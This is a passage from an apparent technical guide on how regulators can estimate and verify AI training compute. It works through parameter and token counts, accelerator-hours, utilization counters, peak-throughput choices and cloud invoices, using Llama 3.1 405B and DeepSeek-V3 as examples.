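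A reviewer can misread older papers by taking D to be the number of tokens processed in training. Kaplan and colleagues use D for the size of the dataset and calculate compute from the batch size and the number of steps. Their standard run processed 131 billion tokens (250,000 steps, each with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens), but their dataset had only 23 billion.

### Reinforcement learning

Generating an answer needs only forward passes, so it takes 2N operations per token, while training on the answer takes 6N. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) adds these two terms over all the rounds of reinforcement learning and counts the tokens in the prompts as well as in the answers:

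Compute ≈ 2 × N × generated tokens + 6 × N × trained tokens

For example, a model with 100 billion active parameters that generates 10 trillion tokens and trains on 2 trillion of them uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP for generation and 1.2 × 10^24 for training, or 3.2 × 10^24 in total. Pretraining on 14 trillion tokens would add 8.4 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.16 × 10^25. A reviewer who left out generation, which the Commission's general rule seems to include, would get 9.6 × 10^24 and place the model below the EU's higher threshold.

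Some published formulas have no separate term for generation. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) counts 6N operations for every processed token. Applying this formula to the 2 trillion trained tokens in the example would miss more than 60% of the compute.

The share can be larger still. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), which reports experiments with an 8.19-billion-parameter model, generation took 89% of the baseline compute. At 2N operations per token for generation and 6N for training, the model generated about 24 tokens for every one it trained on. One reason is that the method drops every group of answers that all receive the same grade.

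Many methods also run a frozen reference copy of the model over the answers, to keep the new model from drifting too far from the old one. This adds another 2N per token. *sGPO* (2026) therefore counts 10N for a token that the model generates, the reference copy scores and the developer trains on. In the example, the reference copy would add 4 × 10^23 if it scored only the trained tokens and 2 × 10^24 if it scored everything, bringing the total to between 3.6 × 10^24 and 5.2 × 10^24. The reviewer therefore needs a separate token count for each of the three operations. If the developer trains on each answer twice, for example, the trained tokens double but the generated ones do not.

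### Llama 3.1 405B in full

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is unusually well documented for a model of its size. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it is a dense transformer with 405 billion parameters, 126 layers and a width of 16,384, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The basic calculation is:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more. They assume that about 95% of the tokens were in sequences of roughly 8,000 tokens and 5% in sequences of 131,000. Meta did the long-sequence training near the end, on about 800 billion tokens, so that the model could handle more text at once.

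The attention formula, with masked positions left out, accounts for the gap. For a sequence of 8,192 tokens, attention takes 6 × 126 × 16,384 × 8,192, or about 1.0 × 10^11 operations per token. For 131,072 tokens, it takes 16 times as many, about 1.6 × 10^12. Operations on the parameters take 2.43 × 10^12 per token at both lengths.

| Part of the calculation | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND | 15.6 trillion | 3.79 × 10^25 |
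| Attention, sequences of 8,192 | 14.8 trillion | 0.15 × 10^25 |
| Attention, sequences of 131,072 | 0.8 trillion | 0.13 × 10^25 |
| Total | | 4.07 × 10^25 |

The long-context stage has 5% of the tokens but produces nearly half of the gap. The rest comes from ordinary attention over the other 95%. Without any long sequences, the detailed figure would have been about 4% above 6ND.

This total depends on assumptions about sequence length and attention masking. Meta increased the sequence length in six stages, so the average during long-context training was below 131,072. If the average was half that, the total falls to 4.01 × 10^25. Meta also masked attention between documents, which lowers the total further. Counting masked positions would instead double the attention operations and raise the total to 4.35 × 10^25.

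It is also unclear whether the 15.6 trillion tokens include the 800 billion from the long-context stage. One passage gives 15.6 trillion as the total for pretraining, while another gives it as the count for the 8,000-token stage and says the long-context stage came afterwards. If the 800 billion tokens are extra, the total is about 4.27 × 10^25 operations. All these figures exclude the six rounds of fine-tuning that Meta ran after pretraining, which a reviewer would have to add using the token counts for those rounds.

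### A mixture-of-experts model from 2026

The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives all the necessary figures. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token, and Arcee AI pretrained it on 17 trillion tokens. With active parameters, 6ND gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With total parameters, it gives 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 31 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU's 10^25 threshold.

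The same mistake matters at the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Trinity Nano, a smaller model in the family, has 6 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. The correct calculation, which uses active parameters, gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP, but using total parameters gives 3.6 × 10^23 and wrongly puts the model above the threshold. The European Commission defines the parameter count in its formula as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for dense models, and a hurried reader could miss that restriction.

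Published figures are also rounded. If "1 billion" stands for anything from 0.5 to 1.5 billion, Trinity Nano's pretraining took between 3 × 10^22 and 9 × 10^22 FLOP. Both figures are below the threshold, but if the estimate were closer to it, a reviewer should calculate the active parameters from the model's files.

### Checking the parameters

The weights file lists the dimensions of every block of weights. Multiplying the dimensions of each block and adding up the results gives the total number of parameters. Epoch AI suggests loading the model in code to count the parameters automatically, or working from a description of the layers if no file is available. The file size gives a quick check on the total. For example, 405 billion parameters at two bytes each take up about 810 gigabytes.

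The published dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B are enough to do this count by hand. Each layer has four blocks of attention weights and three blocks of feed-forward weights, which process each token separately. Two of the attention blocks are much smaller than the other two because several parts of the attention step share them.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, one layer | 2 × 16,384² + 2 × 16,384 × 1,024 | 0.57 billion |
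| Feed-forward, one layer | 3 × 16,384 × 53,248 | 2.62 billion |
| All 126 layers | 126 × 3.19 billion | 401.6 billion |
| Input and output embeddings | 2 × 128,000 × 16,384 | 4.2 billion |
| Total | | 405.8 billion |

For a mixture-of-experts model, the reviewer also needs the configuration file, which gives the number of experts per token. The reviewer should check that both files belong to the model under review. *What Does a Token Cost?* supplies its operation counts with file hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters a file. A regulator could ask a developer to supply hashes too.

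The final weights describe only the finished model, but a developer may have frozen some layers, changed the number of active experts or enlarged the model partway through training. Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, can reveal these changes. For example, frozen weights, unlike trained ones, will be identical in two successive checkpoints.

### Checking the tokens

The token count is harder to check because the finished model does not contain it. The most direct method is to multiply the tokens per batch by the number of steps in the training log, separately for each period with a different batch size.

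Meta gives the largest batch for Llama 3.1 405B as 16M tokens, which could mean 16,000,000 or 16,777,216, a difference of almost 5%. The larger figure is correct, because in the main configuration 128 groups of chips each processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens. Meta used batches half that size until it had processed 2.87 trillion tokens. Taken literally, the published schedule needs about 1.10 million steps to reach 15.6 trillion tokens. If that total excludes the 800 billion long-context tokens, the full run needs about 1.15 million steps, so the step number of the last checkpoint would help to show whether they are included.

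A training log is a more reliable source for the number of tokens processed than a planned schedule. Meta designed its learning-rate schedule, which controls how strongly each step changes the weights, for 1.2 million steps. At the published batch sizes, 1.2 million steps would process about 17.3 trillion tokens, 11% more than Meta reports.

Records from the data loader, the program that feeds text to the chips, provide a second token count. They show which files the run read, how far it got in each and how often it started over. The reviewer can then count the tokens in that text, but only with the model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. On a sample of English text, Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters per token and Llama 2's averages 3.17, so using Llama 2's tokenizer for a Llama 3 run would inflate the count by about 24%.

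For reinforcement learning, the training logs should contain the lengths of the prompts and answers. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) calculates its compute from lengths recorded during the run, and *Divergent Paths* takes its exact number of generated tokens from the logs. A reviewer should ask for these logs early, because the rejected answers may no longer exist.

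An estimator can use checkpoint dates to check whether the step counts are plausible. If checkpoints 1,000 steps apart normally appear every two hours and then start appearing every four, either each step has become larger or the cluster has slowed down or shrunk. The batch-size records should show which. After a hardware failure, a run usually returns to its last checkpoint and repeats some steps. The step count includes these steps only once, although the chips performed them twice.

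### Signs of a wrong count or a missing stage

Dividing token counts by batch size exposes many errors. Meta's paper describes a final phase of "40M tokens" that gradually lowered the learning rate to zero and averaged several checkpoints. At 16.8 million tokens per batch, this phase would last between two and three steps, far too few for either. The number is probably a misprint for 40 billion. Another passage mentions a batch of "8M sequences of 8,192 tokens", which would use up 2.87 trillion tokens in 44 steps, so the 8M must refer to tokens. Neither error changes the total compute much, but a similar error in the main token count could change it a thousandfold.

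Fine-tuning logs can undercount tokens if they record only the answers. Developers usually train the model to predict the answer and ignore its predictions for the prompt, but the chips process both. Meta's fine-tuning examples averaged 846 tokens, of which 310 belonged to the final answer, so a log of only final answers would miss 63% of the tokens.

To look for missing stages, the reviewer can compare the checkpoint weights at the end of each stage with those at the start of the next. If they don't match, some training probably took place in between. The reviewer can also check the first loss values in the log. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives each token almost equal probability, so its loss starts near 11.8, the natural logarithm of 128,000. If the log starts at 2, the model had already been trained.

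The model's abilities can also suggest that training records are missing. If a model handles 128,000 tokens at once but its logs contain only sequences of 8,000, the developer may have left out the long-context stage. For Llama 3.1 405B, that stage took about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP including attention, or 8% of the total. If a model writes long chains of reasoning but has no reinforcement-learning records, the developer may have left out that stage too, though the model could also have learned this by imitating another model.

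### The error that remains

With complete and honest records, N and D should each be correct to within about 1% for a large model. Attention is the main remaining uncertainty. For Llama 3.1 405B, counting attention at every position, including masked ones, gives a total about 15% higher than ignoring attention. A reviewer who knows the sequence lengths and chooses one convention can probably reduce the error to a few percent. This is well within the Commission's 30% margin but short of the "perfect accuracy" that Erben and colleagues list for a finished run.

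Epoch AI gives a much wider range, a factor of three in either direction, even for entries in its most reliable category. That category also includes models whose chip utilization Epoch had to guess, so the range is a poor measure of the uncertainty for a run with full logs.

Erben and colleagues recommend plain 6ND for most cases and a more detailed calculation when the 6ND figure differs a lot from the hardware estimate. A reviewer should also do the detailed calculation when the 6ND figure is near a threshold. A run with the same proportions as Llama's but a 6ND total of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP would come to about 1.02 × 10^25 with attention included, which is enough to trigger a notification.

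## Counting from accelerator-hours and utilization logs

A reviewer can also count from the hardware, using how long the chips ran and how fast they worked:

Training compute = accelerators × seconds × peak performance × utilization

Erben and colleagues recommend this as the main method for regulators. The multiplication is simple, developers usually regard utilization figures as less sensitive than a model's design, and the method works for any training technique. Hours spent generating answers for reinforcement learning count the same way as hours spent training on web text, so the reviewer needs no separate formula for each stage. However, a reviewer can't tell from the hours what the chips were doing. If the counting rule excludes some work, such as evaluations, the reviewer can subtract it only if the developer ran it as separate jobs. The method also misses chips outside the developer's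 control, such as those running another company's model that the developer paid to use to generate data.

### Finding each factor in the records

The job scheduler, the program that assigns chips to tasks, logs when each job started and ended and how many chips it had. To get the total accelerator-hours, the reviewer can multiply each job's duration by its chip count and add up the results for the jobs that belong to the run. The size of the cluster is a poor substitute for the logged chip counts because a run may not use every chip. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in a cluster of about 24,000 chips but used at most 16,384 of them, so the cluster size would give a total about 50% too high.

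The chip's name may not be enough to find its peak performance. The H100 comes in two main versions, and according to an NVIDIA datasheet, the SXM version is about 31% faster than the PCIe version, which fits an ordinary expansion slot.

The number format should be in the training configuration. Without it, the estimate can be far off. In an example from Epoch AI, MedBERT's developers trained it for a week on a single V100 chip but did not report the format or whether they used the chip's special matrix units. Those two details could change the estimate by a factor of four.

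A reviewer can calculate utilization from the throughput log, which records how long each training step took. In an example from NVIDIA's guide to training Llama 3.1 405B, a step processes 252 sequences of 8,192 tokens in 12.8 seconds, or about 161,000 tokens per second. Multiplying this rate by the operations per token and dividing by the number of chips gives the speed of each chip, and dividing that speed by the chip's peak speed gives the utilization. The hardware formula then multiplies by the peak again, so a reviewer whose log already gives FLOP/s per chip can use that speed directly and avoid choosing a peak.

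### Runs that change size

When the number of chips or their speed changes during a run, the reviewer should calculate the compute for each period separately and add the results. Meta reports three configurations for Llama 3.1 405B, with different speeds. The durations in this example are invented, but they give a total of 30.7 million accelerator-hours, close to Meta's real figure.

| Configuration | Chips | Speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | Days | FLOP |
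|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short sequences, fewer chips | 8,192 | 430 | 20 | 0.61 × 10^25 |
| Short sequences, more chips | 16,384 | 400 | 60 | 3.40 × 10^25 |
| Long sequences | 16,384 | 380 | 8 | 0.43 × 10^25 |
| Total | | | 88 | 4.44 × 10^25 |

A reviewer who applied 16,384 chips and 400 trillion FLOP/s to all 88 days would get 4.98 × 10^25, which is 12% too high.

Speed can also change abruptly while the number of chips stays the same. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, describe a run on 256 H100s at NVIDIA, where they work. Someone had left a debugging setting on, so the chips spent most of each step waiting for extra checks. Turning it off raised utilization by a factor of 2.5. Applying the speed measured after the fix to the period before it would badly overstate the compute used in that period.

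For very large runs, chip-by-chip logs become hard to handle. Erben and colleagues expect a hardware failure about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips, so they suggest that regulators accept averages for the number of chips, the utilization and the total runtime. Using averages usually introduces little error. If a run spends half its time on 8,192 chips at 43% utilization and half on 16,384 chips at 38%, multiplying the averages overstates the total by only 2%.

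### Choosing the right peak

Chips work faster with shorter number formats, so each chip has several peak speeds. The figures below are in trillion FLOP/s. Those for the H100 come from NVIDIA's guide, and those for the newer chips come from *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026).

| Chip | 16-bit peak | 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 989 | 1,979 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 |
| B300, SXM version | 2,250 | 4,500 |
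| B300, in a GB300 NVL72 rack | 2,500 | 5,000 |

Datasheets often list a peak speed that assumes sparsity, which is twice the speed without it. Sparsity here means that the developer has set half of the weights to zero in a fixed pattern, which lets the chip skip them. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet (2024), for example, lists 2,000 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit formats, with a footnote giving the speed without sparsity as half that. Epoch AI considers sparsity relevant only to running a finished model, so an estimate of training compute should normally use the lower figure, called the dense peak. A later datasheet gives the sparse 16-bit figure more exactly as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, which is also the chip's dense 8-bit peak, so a reviewer who finds "1,979" in a developer's calculation has to check which of the two it is.

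A developer could in principle train with sparsity, and Erben and colleagues advise adjusting the peak in that case. But the sparse peak counts skipped multiplications as if the chip had performed them, and the same study recommends counting only operations on nonzero weights. The dense peak therefore seems the better choice even for a run that uses sparsity.

Many runs mix formats. Pedersen and colleagues calculate an effective peak by dividing the total operations by the time they would take if each ran at the peak for its own format. If an H100 does 80% of its operations in an 8-bit format and 20% in a 16-bit one, the effective peak is:

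1 / (0.8 / 1,979 + 0.2 / 989) = 1,649 trillion FLOP/s

An ordinary weighted average would give 1,781, which is 8% too high, because the slower operations take up a larger share of the time than of the count.

If the records don't show which number format the chips used, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the shortest one. They accept that this may overestimate the total by up to a factor of two if the real format was twice as long. This assumption is reasonable for deciding which models to examine more closely, but it would be an unfair basis for a fine.

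A utilization percentage also means little unless the developer states which peak it refers to. Pedersen and colleagues followed a run on 6,144 chips that normally mixed 4-, 8- and 16-bit formats but used only 16-bit formats while engineers looked for faults. The chips' speed in FLOP/s stayed about the same, yet reported utilization rose because the 16-bit peak is lower.

Some researchers measure utilization against a peak they observed themselves. In tests of large matrix multiplications, *Democratizing AI* (2025) reached 90% of the advertised peak on the Perlmutter supercomputer's chips, but only 65% on Frontier's. For a third machine, Alps, it cites a benchmark figure of 813 trillion FLOP/s, 82% of the advertised 989. If a developer reports 50% utilization relative to the 813 figure, a reviewer who multiplies that 50% by 989 overestimates the total by 22%.

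### Model and hardware utilization

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the number of operations the model requires, divided by the number the chips could have performed at peak in the same time. Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts every operation the chips executed, including activation recomputation. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters, and each H100 processes 600 tokens per second.

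| Operations counted | Per token | Trillion FLOP/s | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward pass | 6 × 10^11 | 360 | 36% (MFU) |
| The same plus a repeated forward pass | 8 × 10^11 | 480 | 49% (HFU) |

With full recomputation, HFU is a third higher than MFU. The European Commission excludes recomputation, so an estimate for the EU thresholds needs MFU. If a run's total is 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP using MFU, using HFU would give 1.07 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model above the higher threshold of 10^25.

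If the developer recorded only HFU and repeated the whole forward pass, the reviewer can multiply HFU by three quarters to get MFU. Many developers repeat only some layers, or none, so the reviewer needs the training configuration to choose the correction. Meta trained Llama 3 on sequences of 8,000 tokens without recomputation, so the MFU and HFU for that stage should be nearly the same.

### Failures, restarts and idle time

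Accelerator-hours may include time when the chips did no useful training. In one 54-day period of training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta counted 466 interruptions, 47 of them planned. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the unplanned interruptions. Meta still reports that it spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training.

A loss of under 10% over 54 days means less than 17 minutes per interruption on average. Erben and colleagues estimate that failures lowered utilization by only about 1%, which looks too low for the whole effect of the interruptions. It would leave Meta less than two minutes per interruption to find the fault, restart a job on thousands of chips and repeat the steps since the last saved checkpoint. The real loss was probably several percent.

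The reviewer therefore has to use hours and utilization figures that cover the same period. Suppose a developer reserves its chips for 1,000 hours, and they train for 900 of those hours at 40% utilization. The reviewer can use either 900 hours at 40% or 1,000 hours at 36%. Multiplying 1,000 hours by 40% overstates the total by 11%. This mistake is easy to make because developers often measure utilization over a short stretch of smooth running. *Democratizing AI*, for example, reports speeds averaged over eight steps, after two warm-up steps.

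Steps that a run repeats after a failure need a separate correction because they are included in both the hours and the utilization. The step number in the training log jumps back where the repeated steps begin.

Other effects are small. Meta's throughput varied by 1–2% over the day because the chips slowed slightly in the midday heat. A reviewer who samples the logs should take readings at different hours.

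### Llama 3.1 405B from its accelerator-hours

Meta's model card gives 30.84 million H100 hours for Llama 3.1 405B. The card also gives 39.3 million, but that figure covers all three models in the family and would make the estimate 27% too high. Meta reports an MFU of 38–43% of the 16-bit peak, depending on the configuration. The calculation for the lowest figure is:

(30.84 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.38 = 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP

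At 43% utilization, the result is 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. At 41%, Meta's figure for short sequences on 16,384 chips, it is 4.5 × 10^25. The second estimate is 19% above the basic token count of 3.8 × 10^25 and about 11% above the count that includes attention.

Downtime could explain the difference. If 10% of the hours were unproductive and Meta measured its MFU only while the model was training, the total at 41% falls to 4.05 × 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly the estimate from the token count with attention included. The match may be partly luck, because Meta lost less than 10% of the hours, and how much less is unknown. The model card also defines the hours only as the total GPU time required for training each model, so they may include fine-tuning, which the token-based estimate leaves out.

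### DeepSeek-V3 and the doubled peak

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, training on longer sequences took 119,000, and the later stages took 5,000. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining.

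Dividing this total by all the hours gives 327 trillion FLOP/s per chip. If the H800 has the same peaks as the H100, that is 33% of the 16-bit peak or 17% of the 8-bit peak. Using only the pretraining hours, which match the 14.8 trillion tokens better, gives 343 trillion FLOP/s, or 35% and 17% of those peaks. The real speed was somewhat higher, because 6ND omits attention and an extra prediction task that DeepSeek added to training.

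DeepSeek trained with a mix of number formats, including 8-bit, so a reviewer might reasonably choose the 8-bit peak. Either peak gives the right total if the percentage is measured against that peak. Combining 33% with the 8-bit peak gives 6.6 × 10^24, twice the correct figure.

The same mistake is more likely when the reviewer has to assume a utilization. Published percentages for language models mostly describe 16-bit training, and applying them to an 8-bit peak usually gives too high a total. For all of DeepSeek's hours, an assumed 40% gives:

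| Peak used | Trillion FLOP/s | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 989 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3,958 | 1.6 × 10^25 |

With the sparse 8-bit peak, the estimate is nearly five times the token count and wrongly puts the model above the EU's higher threshold.

DeepSeek's figure of 2,664,000 hours for pretraining is exactly its reported rate of 180,000 hours per trillion tokens multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens. The figure may therefore have been calculated from a typical rate, not summed from the scheduler's log. If so, it could leave out restarts and idle time, although DeepSeek says it never had to return to an earlier version of the model. A reviewer with the legal power to obtain the log could use it to check the figure.

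### When the hardware count repeats the token count

Both worked examples depend on the model's parameters and tokens. For DeepSeek-V3, the utilization came from 6ND, so multiplying it by the hours can only return the 6ND total. The Llama calculation has the same problem in a less obvious form, because developers normally calculate MFU from the model's design. NVIDIA's guide gives the usual formula:

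MFU = (sequences per step × operations per sequence) / (seconds per step × chips × peak)

When a reviewer multiplies this MFU by the number of chips, the training time in seconds and the peak throughput per chip, all three cancel. This leaves the number of sequences times the operations per sequence, which is the estimate from the token count again.

A false figure can go unnoticed in this calculation. Suppose a developer reports half of its real tokens and calculates its MFU from that number. The MFU falls from 40% to 20%, and the hardware-based estimate matches the false total. The only visible sign is the rather low utilization, which the developer can blame on a slow network.

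Different versions of the formula can also make MFU figures hard to compare. NVIDIA's guide gives 2.17 × 10^16 operations for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, or about 2.65 × 10^12 per token. This is 9% more than six operations per parameter, and close to the total when attention is counted at every position, including masked ones. For the same run, a developer using NVIDIA's figure would report an MFU 9% higher than one using 6ND.

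The comparison for Llama still shows that Meta's hours, speeds and tokens are consistent with each other, so Meta probably didn't leave several months of chip time out of its token count. It can't show that the parameters and tokens are correct, because both sides of the comparison use them.

Accelerator-hours also set an upper limit on compute that doesn't depend on the model's design, since no chip can exceed its peak throughput. The Frontier Model Forum accepts chip-days multiplied by peak operations as an approximation for initial assessments. For Llama 3.1 405B, this gives 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the US threshold of 10^26 but more than double the real total. If a run would stay below a threshold even at 100% utilization, it didn't cross it, but a limit above the threshold doesn't show that the run did.

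### What monitoring counters measure

The reviewer needs readings from the chips to get an independent utilization figure. The most familiar reading, which standard monitoring tools for NVIDIA chips call "GPU utilization", is unsuitable because it measures the share of time that at least one program was running on the chip, however little of the chip that program used. A program that occupies one of an H100's 132 processing blocks counts as much as a program that occupies all of them. A program that is only waiting for data from other chips also counts.

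Even a chip with every block busy can have a low MFU. According to Pedersen and colleagues, each block of an H100 can perform 4,096 16-bit operations per clock cycle in its tensor cores, the units built for matrix multiplication, but only 256 32-bit operations in its ordinary cores. A chip that used only its ordinary cores, at full speed, would show 100% GPU utilization and about 6% MFU.

Pedersen and colleagues instead combine two other readings, which need no information about the model:

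Utilization ≈ tensor activity × (clock speed / maximum clock speed)

Tensor activity is the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are working. The clock speed also matters because chips slow down to limit heat and power. The H100's advertised peak assumes 1,830 million cycles per second (132 × 4,096 × 1,830 million is about 989 trillion operations per second). In one test of continuous matrix multiplication, the clock averaged 1,352 million cycles per second. At that speed, the tensor cores can reach at most 74% of the peak, or 37% if they are busy half the time.

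The result is closer to HFU than to MFU because the counters include recomputation. Pedersen and colleagues describe a 256-chip run in which the software reported an MFU of 26% while the counters showed 34%. The software had left out recomputation, and including it raised the reported figure to 33%. A reviewer who used 34% without correcting it would have overestimated the total by about 31%, slightly more than the Commission's permitted error.

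The counters also include padding. Chips multiply matrices in fixed-size blocks and fill any gaps with zeros, which adds operations that the model doesn't need. Padding averaged 2–3% for large matrices with convenient dimensions but could exceed 50% for very small ones.

The method still requires knowing the number format, because tensor activity measures how busy the units are, not which format they use. If a developer trained in an 8-bit format but claimed a 16-bit one, the estimate would be half the true total. Profilers can reveal the format because they count the operations in each format separately. They slow the work down, so engineers normally profile only a few steps. A reviewer could ask the developer to repeat some steps under a profiler, then multiply the average operations per step by the number of steps in the log.

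Profiler readings must be converted carefully into a count of operations. On NVIDIA chips, *Pagoda* (2025) counts each addition or multiplication as one operation, each combined multiply-add as two, and each tensor instruction as 2,048, because a tensor instruction performs a whole block of arithmetic. Omitting that last factor would leave out almost all of a language model's compute. Epoch AI warns that profilers can miss some operations and overcount others. In more recent tests, *Democratizing AI* found that its formula matched the profiler's total, and *TokenJoule* (2026) compared predicted matrix operations and memory traffic with chip counters in 151 runs, some of them training runs, and found average errors of 3.3% on the A100 and 6.6% on the H100. *Chopper* (2025) used similar counters on AMD's chips to study the training of language models.

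### How accurate the counters are

Pedersen and colleagues tested their method on 500 random matrix multiplications for each combination of chip and number format. The raw results were usually 1–2 percentage points too high. After a correction for padding, nearly all were within 2 points.

Agreement was less consistent in real training runs. Across 608 jobs on H100s, the average reported MFU was 25.1% and the average from the counters was 25.0%, but the gap between the two varied a lot from job to job, and their correlation was only 0.53. The study's abstract gives a correlation of 0.78, which excludes 82 jobs affected by faulty formulas in the training software. Agreement was better for large jobs. In the groups with 768 chips or more, the average gap was between 0.3 and 4.1 percentage points, or 2% to 12% of the reported MFU.

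A reviewer should want both the reported MFU and the utilization measured by hardware counters, because the formula behind the reported MFU can be wrong. One job on 288 chips reported an MFU of 54%, while the counters showed 26%. The software had assumed that the experts in a mixture-of-experts model processed 2,048 numbers per token, but the model first compressed them to 512. The corrected formula gave 18%, so a hardware-based compute estimate using the reported MFU would have been about three times too high. The counter reading was also too high, and padding may explain part of the gap between 26% and 18%, because the compressed matrices were small.

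Counters are independent of the stated parameters and tokens, but usually not of the developer, who can edit or withhold the readings.

### The error with logged and assumed utilization

With complete scheduler logs, the right peak and a correction for recomputation, counters should give a total within roughly 10–15% of the true value for a large run. Most of this error comes from the gap between counters and MFU, and the rest from padding, repeated steps and uncertain downtime. This error is larger than the few percent error of a careful count from parameters and tokens, but well within the Commission's 30% margin.

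Without utilization logs, the reviewer has to assume a figure. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical of large training runs. The best single value for that range is about 39%, which is off by a factor of 1.3 if the true utilization is at either end. If the resulting estimate is 1.0 × 10^25, the true total could be anywhere from 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25, so the reviewer can't tell which side of the EU's higher threshold the model is on. Erben and colleagues give a wider range of 20–60%, which raises the error factor to 1.7.

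Real runs can fall outside both ranges. In Pedersen and colleagues' data, nine jobs on 5,888 chips averaged an MFU of 13.6%, so assuming 39% would give nearly three times the true total. These were internal research jobs, and a company that spends months on one model has more reason to make training efficient. Pedersen and colleagues describe an MFU of 35–50% as healthy. Epoch AI finds signs that utilization rises by about 10% a year, but its estimate covers only 22 models.

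For 23 models whose developers disclosed enough for both methods, Erben and colleagues report that the hardware and parameter estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4. Some of those hardware estimates probably used an MFU that the developer had calculated from the model's parameter and token counts, so independent estimates may differ by more.

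## Checking the total against cloud invoices and chip inventories

The logs and utilization figures behind a hardware count usually come from the developer. Cloud companies and chip vendors keep their own records of what they rented out or sold, so invoices and inventories can be used to check the developer's figures. They give an upper bound on the accelerator-hours the developer could have used, but don't show what the chips did in those hours.

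A limit of this kind makes exaggeration easier to detect than concealment. If a developer claims 30 million accelerator-hours but rented only 20 million, something is wrong. But a developer near a legal threshold has a reason to underreport, and a claim of 5 million hours is compatible with an invoice for 20 million. The reviewer then has to account for the other 15 million.

### From an amount billed to a number of operations

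Converting an invoice takes four steps:

1. Subtract charges for anything other than accelerators, such as storage, networking and support.
2. Divide the rest by the price per accelerator-hour to get the hours billed.
3. Subtract the hours in which the chips were idle or did other work.
4. Convert the remaining hours to FLOP with the hardware formula.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the same relationship in the other direction, to turn operations into dollars:

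Cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per accelerator-hour

Suppose a developer pays $16 million for the months in which it trained a model on rented H100s. Storage, networking and support account for $1.6 million. The contract price is $1.80 per accelerator-hour, so the remaining $14.4 million paid for 8 million hours. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, that comes to 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP. The result is easy to get wrong:

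| Conversion | Hours (million) | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Contract price, all hours spent on the run | 8.0 | 1.14 × 10^25 |
| Storage, networking and support left in | 8.9 | 1.27 × 10^25 |
| List price of $3 instead of the contract price | 4.8 | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| A quarter of the hours idle or spent on other work | 6.0 | 8.5 × 10^24 |

Two of the four results are below the EU's higher threshold and two are above it. Some contracts include storage and networking in the hourly price. For these, the reviewer should divide the whole bill by that price, because subtracting the services first would remove them twice.

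An itemized invoice makes most of this unnecessary because it lists the hours directly. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports that cloud companies already record the type of hardware each customer requests and the hours they use it. A reviewer should therefore ask for the usage lines and rely on the dollar amount only as a last resort.

The unit also needs checking, since an "hour" on an invoice can refer to one chip, a server with eight chips or a whole cluster. The logbook for OPT-175B, a language model from Meta, lists a price of $2,500 an hour for the cluster, and training took 793.5 hours, for a total of $1.98 million. A reviewer who divides the total by the hourly price gets 793.5 cluster-hours, and still needs the number of chips to convert them to accelerator-hours.

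### The $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a training cost of $5.576 million, which DeepSeek calculated by multiplying 2.788 million H800 hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Dividing the cost by that price therefore returns the reported hours but does not independently confirm them. The report also describes the 2,048 chips as DeepSeek's own cluster, so there may be no invoice for this amount.

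The figure still shows how much the estimate depends on the price. The operation counts below assume an average of 327 trillion FLOP/s per chip, the speed implied by DeepSeek's token count and chip-hours.

| Assumed price per hour | Hours (million) | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| $1.16 | 4.81 | 5.7 × 10^24 |
| $1.50 | 3.72 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| $2.00 | 2.79 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| $3.00 | 1.86 | 2.2 × 10^24 |

The lowest price, about $1.16 an hour, comes from *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), which predicts about 2.5 million hours and $2.9 million for the same model. Its hours are only about 10% below DeepSeek's, but its cost is about half. A reviewer who divided DeepSeek's stated cost by that study's price would get 72% too many hours. The error wouldn't change the legal result, since the total would pass 10^25 FLOP only if the price were below about 66 cents an hour.

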